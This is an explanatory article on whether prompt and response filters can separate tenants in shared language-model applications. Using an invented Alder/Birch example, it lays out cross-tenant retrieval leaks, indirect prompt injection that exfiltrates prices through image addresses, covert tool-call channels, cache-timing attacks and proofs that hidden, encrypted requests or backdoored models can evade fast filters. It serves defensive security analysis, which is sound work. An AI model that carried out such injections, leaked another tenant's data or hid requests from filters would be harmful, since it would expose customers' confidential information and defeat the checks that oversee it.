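# Whether Prompt and Response Filters Can Serve as Security Boundaries Between Tenants of Language Model Applications

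## Tenants, filters and security boundaries

A multi-tenant application is software that serves many customers from shared infrastructure. Each customer, typically a company whose employees are the users, is called a tenant, and the operator promises that no tenant can reach another's data. Many of these applications now include a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, and operators often add filters around it. A prompt filter checks text before it reaches the model, and can block or rewrite it. A response filter checks the model's output before it reaches the user or another program. Some operators rely on these filters to keep tenants apart, but *How to leverage generative AI in cloud apps*, a guide from the cloud security company Wiz, recommends treating them as weak boundaries.

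Suppose a software vendor sells a support assistant to two companies, Alder and Birch. The assistant answers employees' questions from company documents such as manuals, support tickets and contracts, and the vendor keeps both companies' documents in one searchable store, the index. If an Alder employee tries to use the assistant to learn the prices in Birch's contract, that is a cross-tenant attack, an attempt by one tenant, or by someone using its account, to read or alter another tenant's data or results. Sharing a store between tenants is ordinary practice. The database company MongoDB, for example, recommends in its vector search documentation that developers store all tenants' data in a single collection and distinguish the tenants within it.

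### How a shared application handles a request

When the Alder employee logs in, an identity provider confirms who they are. The application passes their question, with a token that carries this identity, to an orchestrator, which is ordinary code that coordinates the other parts. The orchestrator searches the index for passages relevant to the question. It then assembles a prompt from those passages, the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation and the question, and sends it to the model. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* describes the core of this sequence, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

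The model may return an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an order or send an email. If it requests a tool, the orchestrator runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, perhaps several times. The application then sends the user the answer and stores the exchange as history to use in later prompts.

A prompt filter can run before the search, where it receives only the question, or after it, where it receives the full prompt, including the retrieved documents. A response filter runs between the model and the user or tool that receives its output.

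The search itself deserves a closer look, because it decides whether Birch's contract enters an Alder prompt at all. A common method converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and returns the passages nearest to the question. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that such a ranking measures relevance and takes no account of permission. They write the condition for a safe search as

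{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where *D* is the pooled documents of all tenants, *q* the question, *θ* a relevance threshold, and *P* a policy that permits or denies user *u* the document *d*. If the second condition is missing, a question about Birch's prices brings back Birch's contract simply because nothing else in the index matches so well.

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, measured how often this happens. They set up three invented tenants with 100 documents each and some overlap of topics, then sent 300 questions in which a user from one tenant asked about another's documents. Without the permission rule, the search returned at least one forbidden passage for 98 to 100% of the questions, though a model might still leave some of that material out of its answer. They also sent 90 prompts containing manipulative instructions, and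 62 to 80% of these retrieved another tenant's data through ordinary relevance ranking. Without the rule, an attacker can therefore retrieve another tenant's data just by asking about the right subject. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in a protocol that connects models to tools, also describes a more deliberate attack, in which a query is worded so that its embedding lands near another tenant's private document.

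An access check is a rule in ordinary code that uses the user's verified identity to decide which data a search may fetch. The vendor's search in the running example has no such check, so it adds Birch's contract to the Alder employee's prompt, and only the filters can prevent that employee from seeing the prices.

Alder and Birch might share several components, including the index and the foundation model. The foundation model is trained on general data before any customer arrives, so it holds neither company's documents and poses little risk of this kind. The risk is greater if the vendor has fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further, on Birch's documents, because the model may then retain some of their content.

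| Component | What it holds in the example | When Wiz accepts sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | General training, no tenant's documents | Always |
| Model fine-tuned on one tenant's data | Possible traces of that tenant's documents | Never |
| Index | Both companies' documents | Only if it contains no user data and users cannot influence its contents |
| Prompt and response history | Both companies' conversations | If the model cannot interact with it, and with row-level security |
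| User configuration | Each company's settings | If the model cannot interact with it, and with row-level security |

Row-level security is a database rule that limits each user to certain rows. By Wiz's standard, the vendor should not have put Alder's and Birch's documents in one index. Tools can also undo a separation because, as Arceo and Narsing note, an application often calls a tool with its own credentials, which may allow more access than the user's would.

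### Kinds of filter and what they receive

An exact-match filter blocks text that contains listed strings or patterns. For instance, the vendor could block any prompt from Alder, or any response to Alder, that contains the word "Birch". *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, rates such filters as effective for well-defined patterns like email addresses or particular company terms, but less effective for subtle injections or private information with no fixed form.

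A classifier filter uses a trained model to judge whether text is unsafe, often by giving it a score that the operator compares with a threshold. Microsoft's commercial product Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Other operators use a general language model as judge, giving it the text and written instructions about what to look for. This handles meaning and context better, but every check requires another model call, an expense that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as often significant.

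Rewriting filters change text rather than allowing or blocking it. A filter may paraphrase a prompt to try to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, alters external documents so that the model can distinguish them from the user's instructions. It puts random markers around the document, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole text. It also adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to follow any instructions in the document.

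Filters also differ in how much of the conversation they receive. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against harmful requests, distinguishes filters that examine single words or word fragments from those that examine a whole prompt or response and those that examine the entire session. Its formal definition gives the filter one thing to assess, which is the prompt, the response or the model's internal state, and the filter returns "allow" or "block". The definition does not include the user's identity. This hardly matters for harmful content, since instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks, but it matters a great deal for tenants. A sentence stating what Birch pays per user is a correct answer when a Birch employee asks and a leak when an Alder employee does. The vendor can tell the filter which company is asking, but the filter must then work out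 whose information the text contains from the text alone.

Prompt and response filters also tend to work in isolation. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard, two widely known filtering systems, treat the two checks as independent components that share no state. A suspicious prompt therefore does not make the check on the response any stricter. Most assistants also display an answer word by word as the model produces it, which complicates response filtering. A filter that needs the complete answer makes the user wait. FINOS warns that a filter that checks the answer during display may let sensitive words appear briefly before withdrawing them.

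### Attacks and how researchers count them

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST compares this with SQL injection, in which a database runs user input as a command.

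In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. The Alder employee might type a message claiming that the vendor's rule about other customers no longer applies. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, and NIST classes it as one kind of direct attack. Much of the research on filters concerns jailbreaks for harmful content. Its results need some care when applied to tenants, because a contract price contains nothing that a filter trained on dangerous requests would detect.

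An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in content that the model reads. Suppose the Alder employee can add documents to the shared index, and adds one that the application will later retrieve for a Birch employee's question. The document tells the model to find Birch's prices and put them into the web address of an image. When the Birch employee's browser loads the image, it sends the prices to a server that the attacker controls. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes this image method among several ways of getting data out. Although the Birch employee had every right to read the contract, Alder's document should not have been in that prompt.

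The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeed. These two rates can differ greatly. If the Alder employee tries 200 wordings and one of them yields the prices, the rate is 0.5% per attempt and 100% per goal, and Birch will care about the second number. Wang and colleagues also report how many attacks get past the filter, whether or not the model then complies. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or responses that a filter wrongly blocks. At 1%, an assistant that receives 10,000 legitimate questions a day turns away 100 of them.

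*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocked 517 of 520 requests from AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful requests, and 181 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, which also contains safe prompts written to look alarming. The model answered two of the three AdvBench requests that got through and 15 of the 19 unsafe XSTest prompts, giving attack success rates of 0.4% and 7.5%. The filter also blocked 24 of the safe prompts. Automatic counts of refusals need checking too. In the run without the filter, the model gave a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties, but a detector that searched for refusal keywords counted it as a refusal.

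AdvBench and XSTest are fixed tests, made up of prompts written beforehand. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and changes the attack to suit. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters lower the success rates of attacks on curated lists, but they lose some of their effect against adaptive attackers, such as those who spread an instruction over several turns of conversation. A competitor with an account and a few hours to spend is more like an adaptive attacker than a fixed test.

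### What makes a separation a security boundary

Engineers use "boundary" loosely, but Microsoft needs an exact definition to decide which reported flaws in Windows it will repair. Its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018, defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. For example, a security boundary separates two users of the same computer, so that neither may read or tamper with the other's data without authorisation. Another separates virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine.

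When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to meet the bar for a repair. If both answers are yes, the company intends to issue an update or guidance, where commercially reasonable. If either is no, by default it will only consider the problem for a later version. A boundary in this sense is a commitment by its maker, who intends it to hold against every attacker and treats a failure as a defect.

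A defence-in-depth feature carries no such commitment. It makes attacks harder but may have limits by design, so nothing should depend on it alone. Windows has many such features, including address space layout randomisation, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where a program's parts sit in memory. Microsoft does not by default release fixes for bypasses of these features, reasoning that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself because the attacker must also find a flaw in a real boundary or use another technique, such as deceiving a person.

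A way of separating tenants can be useful and widely used without being a security boundary. Windows Server Containers let several applications run on one machine, each with its own allotment of resources, while sharing the kernel, the core of the operating system. In January 2019 Microsoft added them to its list of non-boundaries. Microsoft says in its criteria that they are not for "hostile multitenancy", where one tenant may attack another, and directs customers in that position to Hyper-V Isolated Containers, which the virtual machine boundary protects. The ordinary containers still suit tenants who trust one another. Microsoft counts a component as a boundary only if it has named it as one.

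These criteria cover Windows, not language model services, but Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* adapts severity ratings to AI. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data without that user doing anything, and as important if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue. Getting a forbidden phrase past a filter therefore matters little to the rating unless it also exposes someone's data.

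Microsoft classes Prompt Shields as a probabilistic defence, which lowers the chance of an attack but may miss some, and treats such defences as defence in depth. It advises developers to design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. NIST likewise describes input and output classifiers as supplementary assurance, and adds that they can be attacked themselves. A filter in this role needs a stronger defence behind it. The vendor serving Alder and Birch has none, so anyone who gets past the filter can obtain Birch's prices, and Microsoft's reasoning for leaving a bypass unrepaired does not apply.

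## The argument for treating filters as weak boundaries

In 2023, when many companies were first adding language models to their cloud products, Wiz advised operators to treat prompt and response filters as "weak security boundaries" and to use them in addition to stronger ones, such as a separate index for each tenant. The advice applied "for the time being", until filters had proved effective against cross-tenant flaws. Microsoft's criteria for Windows have no category of weak boundary, and under them such filters would be defence-in-depth features.

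### The PEACH framework

The recommendation draws on PEACH, a method for reviewing tenant isolation that Wiz had released the year before. Wiz researchers and others had found several flaws in cloud services that could have let an attacker read other customers' data. *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* traces these flaws to badly implemented boundaries, usually made worse by otherwise harmless bugs in customer-facing interfaces.

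A reviewer using PEACH lists every interface that customers can reach and judges each one's complexity, which is the degree of control an attacker has over how the system processes their input. A dropdown menu is very simple, while an interface that runs any code a customer submits is highly complex. Wiz uses complexity to predict where flaws are likely.

The reviewer then records whether tenants share the interface or have their own copies, and what separates the copies. Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* lists six kinds of separation: separate physical machines; separate virtual machines; separate containers; separate networks; shared storage in which each tenant's data needs its own key; and separate roles that forbid any action on another tenant's resources.

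Because operators can build the same kind of separation well or badly, PEACH also measures five hardening factors, whose initials form its name.

| Factor | What Wiz looks for | What this would mean for Alder and Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Minimal permissions, verified before each operation | Code working for Alder has no permission to read Birch's documents |
| Encryption | A unique key for each tenant's data | Alder's key cannot decrypt Birch's contract |
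| Authentication | A unique, validated key or certificate for each tenant | Alder's certificate does not work for Birch's account |
| Connectivity | No connections between hosts without approval | A machine working for Alder cannot contact Birch's |
| Hygiene | No stray credentials, tools or logs that would help an attacker | Alder's logs contain nothing about Birch's activity |

Isolation between tenants is only as strong as its weakest part. In 2021, for example, Wiz disclosed ChaosDB, an attack on a Microsoft database service. The service's isolation looked strong, but the attack exploited gaps in all five factors behind it.

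An operator who finds a weakness can simplify the interface, strengthen the separation, or give each tenant its own copy of more components. According to Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation*, well-hardened virtual machines suit interfaces of any complexity. Containers are usually adequate for simple interfaces, but complex interfaces need more than a container. Copies cost money, so Wiz recommends duplicating the complex components first.

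Text filters are not among the six kinds of separation, and the five factors hardly apply to them, since a filter has no keys or permissions that differ between tenants. A prompt filter is closer to input sanitisation, which Wiz lists among the ways to make an interface simpler. But it simplifies an interface much less than a dropdown menu does, because a tester can try every option in a twelve-item menu but not every prompt that a filter allows, even if the filter blocks a million others.

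### Why a prompt counts as a complex interface

Wiz considers a prompt comparable, at worst, to a database query or to code that a customer runs on the operator's machines. It rates the prompt's complexity by what else the model can reach, because the model does not change when someone talks to it. The rating is medium if the model has no access to its surroundings or can only read them, and higher if it can write to other components. Wiz advises reviewers who know nothing about the implementation to assume high complexity.

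If the vendor's assistant only reads manuals, support tickets and contracts, its prompt would be a medium-complexity interface. The rating would rise if the assistant could also close tickets or send emails. Wiz rates the index separately and counts it as highly complex once tenants can add documents, because one tenant's document can then influence another tenant's answers.

These ratings measure how much an attacker can control, not how much they can expose. An assistant that can only read the shared index can still reveal Birch's prices, so a medium rating does not mean those prices are safe.

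The vendor could make the prompt simpler by limiting the length of answers, cutting the model's access to other components, or replacing the text box with a menu. Wiz acknowledges that constraining input reduces functionality. For example, a support assistant limited to twelve fixed questions would be easy to secure but would have little need for a language model.

PEACH tells an operator where to put strong separation. The case that a filter cannot provide it has three premises, which Wiz does not set out in this form:

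- A filter judges text, while a tenant rule concerns who may see whose data.
- A filter that generalises from examples will make mistakes, and the attacker chooses its inputs.
- A boundary must cover every path to the data.

### Text does not show who owns it

A filter that receives only the words "What does Birch pay per user?" must treat an Alder employee and a Birch employee alike. The question also contains no trick, so a filter trained to recognise manipulation has no basis for blocking it. Plain questions like this were enough to retrieve other tenants' documents in Arceo and Narsing's experiment.

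Company names are a poor guide to ownership. Suppose Birch also sells office furniture and has sent Alder a quotation, which Alder keeps in its files. Alder's employees should be able to read the quotation, although it contains both the word "Birch" and a price. But a price list in Birch's own files may never mention Birch.

A vendor could make a filter work as a boundary by telling it who is asking and who owns each document, but this may turn the filter into an access check. Suppose the orchestrator labels every retrieved passage with its owner and removes any passage whose label does not match the user's verified company. This is an access check because the decision depends only on the labels, so rewording the question or the passage cannot change it. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, for example, recommends a "pre-retrieval authorization filter". The operator tags each document on arrival with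 the users or groups who may retrieve it, and the search applies those tags before ranking documents by meaning.

Ownership is harder to check once the model has written its answer, because one sentence may combine facts from three passages and has no owner label. The vendor could still compare labels, though crudely, by blocking every answer whose prompt contained a Birch passage. If a filter instead reads the answer to decide whether it reveals anything of Birch's, its decision again depends on the wording, even if the filter knows that the user works for Alder.

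The premise therefore holds for filters that decide from text, but it does not rule out an access check placed where a filter would be. Access checks also depend on correct labels. If an upload script files Birch's contract under Alder, the check will allow Alder to read it every time.

### The attacker chooses the inputs

A classifier filter learns from examples, so it will misjudge some new text. A fixed test estimates how often it misses attacks like those in the test, but an adaptive attacker can look for other kinds of attack and needs to find only one that works.

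An attacker can get past a filter with a low miss rate by trying many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent. Near-identical wordings tend to fail together, which lowers the chance, and an attacker may learn from each refusal, which raises it.

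The vendor could also suspend an account after several blocked prompts, which would make it much harder to search for a working prompt. A filter is useful in this role even if it misses some attacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C likewise recommends logging and monitoring, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and their early failures can reveal them.

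In a December 2025 article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, a technical director there, disputes the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection that NIST and others draw. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never interprets user input as part of it. A language model has no equivalent mechanism, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Detecting injections, marking data and training models to prioritise instructions all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

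He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He advises limiting what the deputy can do, and favours a rule from an online discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's information keeps only that party's privileges. An assistant answering an Alder employee could then fetch only what that employee could. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

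This reasoning concerns the model that reads the prompt, and a separate filter need not share all its weaknesses. A small classifier that outputs only a score cannot be made to send an email, though an attacker can still write a prompt to which it wrongly gives a low score. Because the main model can be confused, any attack that passes the filter may work, and experiments are needed to measure how many pass.

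A general language model used as a judge is more vulnerable, because it also reads instructions and data in one stream. Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, adds that a judge from the same model family as the model it checks shares that model's blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checking, so it has an interest in making this claim, but an operator can address the problem by choosing a judge from a different family.

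The premise largely does not apply to exact-match filters, because they do not generalise and the vendor knows precisely what they block. However, they miss anything that is not on the list. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases in prompts, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Exact matching is easier to justify for responses, where the vendor may be able to list the secrets themselves, such as account numbers. A stricter control of the same sort forces the model's output into a fixed format, such as a product name and a price. Wiz regards this as one of the most effective defences against injection but notes that data can still leak within the permitted fields. For example, a price field could contain Birch's price instead of Alder's.

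### Repairable defects and expected failures

Attackers have broken virtual machines and databases too. If occasional failure disqualified a control, nothing would count as a security boundary, so the argument against filters depends on their failing differently from virtual machines and databases.

One difference between virtual machines and filters is how their makers can respond to a failure. If a researcher shows that one virtual machine can read another's memory, this contradicts the design, and engineers can look for the faulty code and correct it, after which the attack no longer works on updated machines. When a classifier misses a prompt, there may be no faulty code to find, and its maker expects the method to miss some prompts. The maker can train the classifier on the missed prompt, as Microsoft does in its continual updates to Prompt Shields, but the classifier may still miss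 the next wording.

Microsoft's July 2025 account of its defences similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as Prompt Shields, from deterministic ones. A deterministic defence guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains a language model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees", but concedes that they are not available for every purpose. For example, detecting indirect prompt injection deterministically remains an open research problem.

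Randomness is only one reason a filter can be unreliable. Microsoft attributes the uncertainty of probabilistic defences to randomness in the system, such as the way a model selects its words, but a classifier with no random step can still give the same prompt the same wrong score every time. An exact-match filter is also deterministic, but it guarantees only that certain strings will not pass, whereas Birch needs a guarantee that covers its data however the model words it.

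The distinction between repairable and expected failure has limits. A defect that engineers can repair may still go unrepaired for years. SQL injection has a proper remedy, but David C recounts that the attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Ordinary code also does not automatically make a boundary. Microsoft, for example, lists Windows Server Containers as a non-boundary.

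Filters can also have repairable defects. If the vendor's filter skips the text inside attachments, an engineer can fix that in an afternoon. Deterministic defences cover only the attacks someone has thought of. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could send out data through an image's address, Microsoft blocked that method and took similar steps against others, such as certain untrusted links. Each block is reliable, but the list of blocked methods may be incomplete, just as a list of forbidden phrases may be.

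The remaining difference is that the maker of an access check can promise that no Alder request ever fetches a Birch document, and treat every exception as a bug, while the maker of a classifier can promise only an error rate. In practice, though, a well-tuned filter might still leak less in a given year than a database whose administrator forgot to switch on row-level security.

### Paths that avoid the filter

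A filter can protect only the text that passes through it. Some cross-tenant leaks involve no forbidden text at all.

One such path is a shared cache. Servers that run language models often save the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them to respond faster when a later prompt begins with the same text. *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes how an attacker can send guesses at another tenant's prompt and time the replies. A fast reply suggests that another tenant recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, and the timing difference is statistically significant (*p* < 10⁻⁸). The attacker's prompts can be innocent, so neither filter has anything to block. The serving program vLLM can give each tenant a separate section of the cache, but does not do so by default.

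The search can leak in a similar way. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that many applications search the whole index first and apply access rules to the results afterwards. The number of results, their relevance scores and the time taken can reveal something about another tenant's documents, even if the application never returns one. Conventional flaws in the database also matter, because an attacker who can query it directly bypasses the filter. HackerDNA cites two flaws in Milvus and RAGFlow, programs used for this kind of search, each with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

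Tools give attackers more ways around filters. Microsoft describes a covert channel in which injected text makes the model either call a tool or not call it, and an attacker who can observe the effect learns one bit. Suppose Alder plants a document that makes Birch's assistant open a certain web page only if Birch pays more than $50 per user. The request for the page contains no price, so a filter that looks for prices will pass it. Ten such yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one price among 1,024. Wiz adds that in applications with several cooperating models, a compromised model can pass instructions to the others without using the user's input channel, where the prompt filter usually sits.

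This premise counts against any single control, including access checks. A check that runs after the search does not prevent leaks through result counts, and even a perfect check on documents does not prevent leaks through cache timing. An operator has to separate tenants on each path, which is why PEACH reviews every interface individually. Because other paths exist, a filter cannot be the only boundary. The argument that a filter is also inadequate on the path it covers depends on the other two premises.

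### Where the main organisations stand

Microsoft, the NCSC's David C, and OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common security risks are widely used, all advise operators to design for injections that succeed. OWASP published its latest list for language model applications in August 2026. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the list, the most effective approach is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, calls in an OWASP statement (2026) for "enforceable controls" around systems that will sometimes be fooled. HackerDNA reports that OWASP's guidance on prompt injection opens by stating that no reliable prevention exists, and that input filters lose effectiveness against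 adaptive attackers.

The evidence behind OWASP's ranking is more mixed than its advice suggests. Prompt injection came first, but practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking and recorded incidents only 25%. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that few successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded incidents if attacks were rare or victims failed to notice them. And if OWASP is right, filters may deserve some of the credit. The incident count also covers prompt injection in general, so it provides little evidence about attacks between tenants.

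Wiz has become more skeptical of filters since 2023. In its newer guide, it concludes that prompt firewalls, another name for these filters, are insufficient alone and fail against adaptive attacks. Wiz sells a competing approach, which monitors logs for attacks that bypassed the filters instead of blocking text in real time. But some companies that sell filters agree with Wiz. Mend.io offers runtime guardrails but also endorses OWASP's advice to build systems in which a manipulated model can do little damage.

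Akamai says its filter, Firewall for AI, inspects prompts and responses, "stopping threats" before attackers can misuse tools or extract company data. A filter that did this against every attacker would be a security boundary. David C warns buyers about such claims, and advises them to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk of injection rather than those who claim to stop it.

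Microsoft's documentation is not wholly consistent on this point either. *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* warns that no single defence is sufficient and that Prompt Shields may block legitimate actions. It also recommends them, together with a system that tracks where data came from, as a way to "enforce strong boundaries" on a model's behaviour. A developer who read only that recommendation could easily conclude that the filter was enough to keep Alder out of Birch's files.

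## Mathematical results on the limits of filtering

The advice to treat filters as weak boundaries rests mostly on engineering judgement, but three groups have proved theorems about what filters cannot do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study filters that rewrite prompts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters that judge text by its meaning. None of them wrote about tenants, so their results need some adapting before they apply to Alder and Birch.

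### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

Operators usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model behind it. Ball and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit that difference by hiding a forbidden request inside an innocent-looking prompt, so that recovering the request takes more computation than the filter can use but less than the model can.

The lock is a time-lock puzzle, a problem that its maker can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced such puzzles in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. In their version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n* and picks a starting number *r*. The solver squares *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, squares that remainder, and so on, *t* times. The solution is

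*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working together should be hardly faster than one. The maker, who knows the two primes, can take a shortcut.

Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that *n* is 77, and the solver must square 2 ten times. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little here, but if *t* is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications. Anyone could find the primes when *n* is 77, but if *n* has 600 digits, no published method can find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

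The attacker encrypts the forbidden request with the puzzle's solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits, which would stand out in a prompt, so the attacker has to turn them into ordinary text. A language model can do this because it picks each word at random from a set of likely words. If the model would write "please" with probability 1/4, for example, a program can read two random bits and write "please" only if both are 0. The attacker runs this process with the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of random ones. The result reads like any other text from that model, and anyone who has the same model can reverse the process to recover the bits.

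Ball and colleagues then construct a model that looks for a puzzle in every prompt. It recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and decrypts whatever is inside. If it finds a request on its list of forbidden requests, it answers that request. Otherwise, it almost always answers the prompt as written. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can identify the prompts that contain a hidden request only slightly better than by guessing.

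Their theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If the puzzle is as hard as cryptographers believe, then for each such source there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce forbidden output, and no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The model needs time roughly proportional to *t*, and "much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, for some constant *ε* between 0 and 1. If *ε* were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took fewer than about a million. It would not cover a filter that used a tenth of the model's computation.

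No company would deliberately build a model that searches its prompts for puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived. They still see the result as a warning, because weaknesses that look artificial in theory have later caused real losses. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed far-fetched until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. A later paper reported a related weakness in deployed filters.

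Ball and colleagues also prove versions that need no time-lock puzzle, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. The attacker can encrypt the request directly if the two share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it. These versions hold even against filters that run longer than the model, because extra time helps little without the key. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone could bring about this kind of cooperation by tampering with a model's training data to plant a secret key.

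The main theorem would not apply if the operator gave the filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt this makes sense, because an operator with such a capable and trustworthy filter could use it instead of the untrusted model. The vendor serving Alder and Birch might still want both, but it would pay about twice as much for every question.

### Responses with hidden harm

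A response filter has more information than a prompt filter because it can examine both the prompt and the response. Ball and colleagues prove that response filters are limited too, using what they call a harmfulness oracle. This is a function that gives every response a number, where 0 means harmless and higher numbers mean more harm. The oracle represents the response's effects in the world after its release. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it while the application is running, though both may have learned from past examples.

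They prove that for any model whose responses vary enough, there are a second model of similar speed and an oracle that rates the second model's responses as harmful. No efficient filter can tell the two models' responses apart, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof reuses the hidden puzzle, which the second model places in its response, and the oracle rates the response by the puzzle's solution. The oracle's running time is unlimited because nobody has to run it as a program.

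The proof works because Ball and colleagues can choose the oracle that defines harm. Their motivating case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, where the harm is hard to foresee. Leaks between tenants are simpler because a response either lets the Alder employee work out Birch's price or does not. If the price sits behind a puzzle that would take centuries to solve, neither the filter nor the employee can read it. An easier puzzle would let the employee read the price sooner, but would also give the filter a better chance of reading it. To leak the price, an attacker needs a code that the employee can read but the filter cannot.

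### Cryptographic discoveries in 2026

The proof about prompt filters assumes that nobody can shortcut the repeated squaring. Anyone who could factor *n* into its two primes could use the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) treats every shortcut as a form of factoring, but Ball and colleagues note that nobody has proved that a solver must do the squarings one by one.

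On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not name the systems. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but also declined to identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

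Outside experts have tried to infer from the NSA's advice whether the discovery affects RSA, an encryption method that also depends on the difficulty of factoring. The NSA still accepts RSA if *n* has at least 3,072 bits. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suspects a weakness in certain elliptic curves, a different family of methods, and thinks RSA might be fine as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the NSA gave the same advice on RSA before the discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" but that he could not yet give all the details. His statement also tells people to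 assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, no published result breaks the puzzle, but the undisclosed discovery leaves some doubt. A quantum attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published the same week matters less, because Ball and colleagues' proof does not use lattices. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) describes other time-lock puzzles, built from lattices and different mathematical structures, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with them.

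If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, the main proof would fail, but real filters would be no better at spotting attacks. The version with a shared secret key would still hold, since it relies only on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

### Filters that rewrite prompts

Rewriting a prompt may not destroy a message hidden in it. Ball and colleagues show this using watermarks, which are hidden signals that a model can embed in its text. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a forbidden request in a way that survives the same edits. The result covers only the edits that the watermark survives, and no existing watermark provably survives every edit that keeps a text's meaning.

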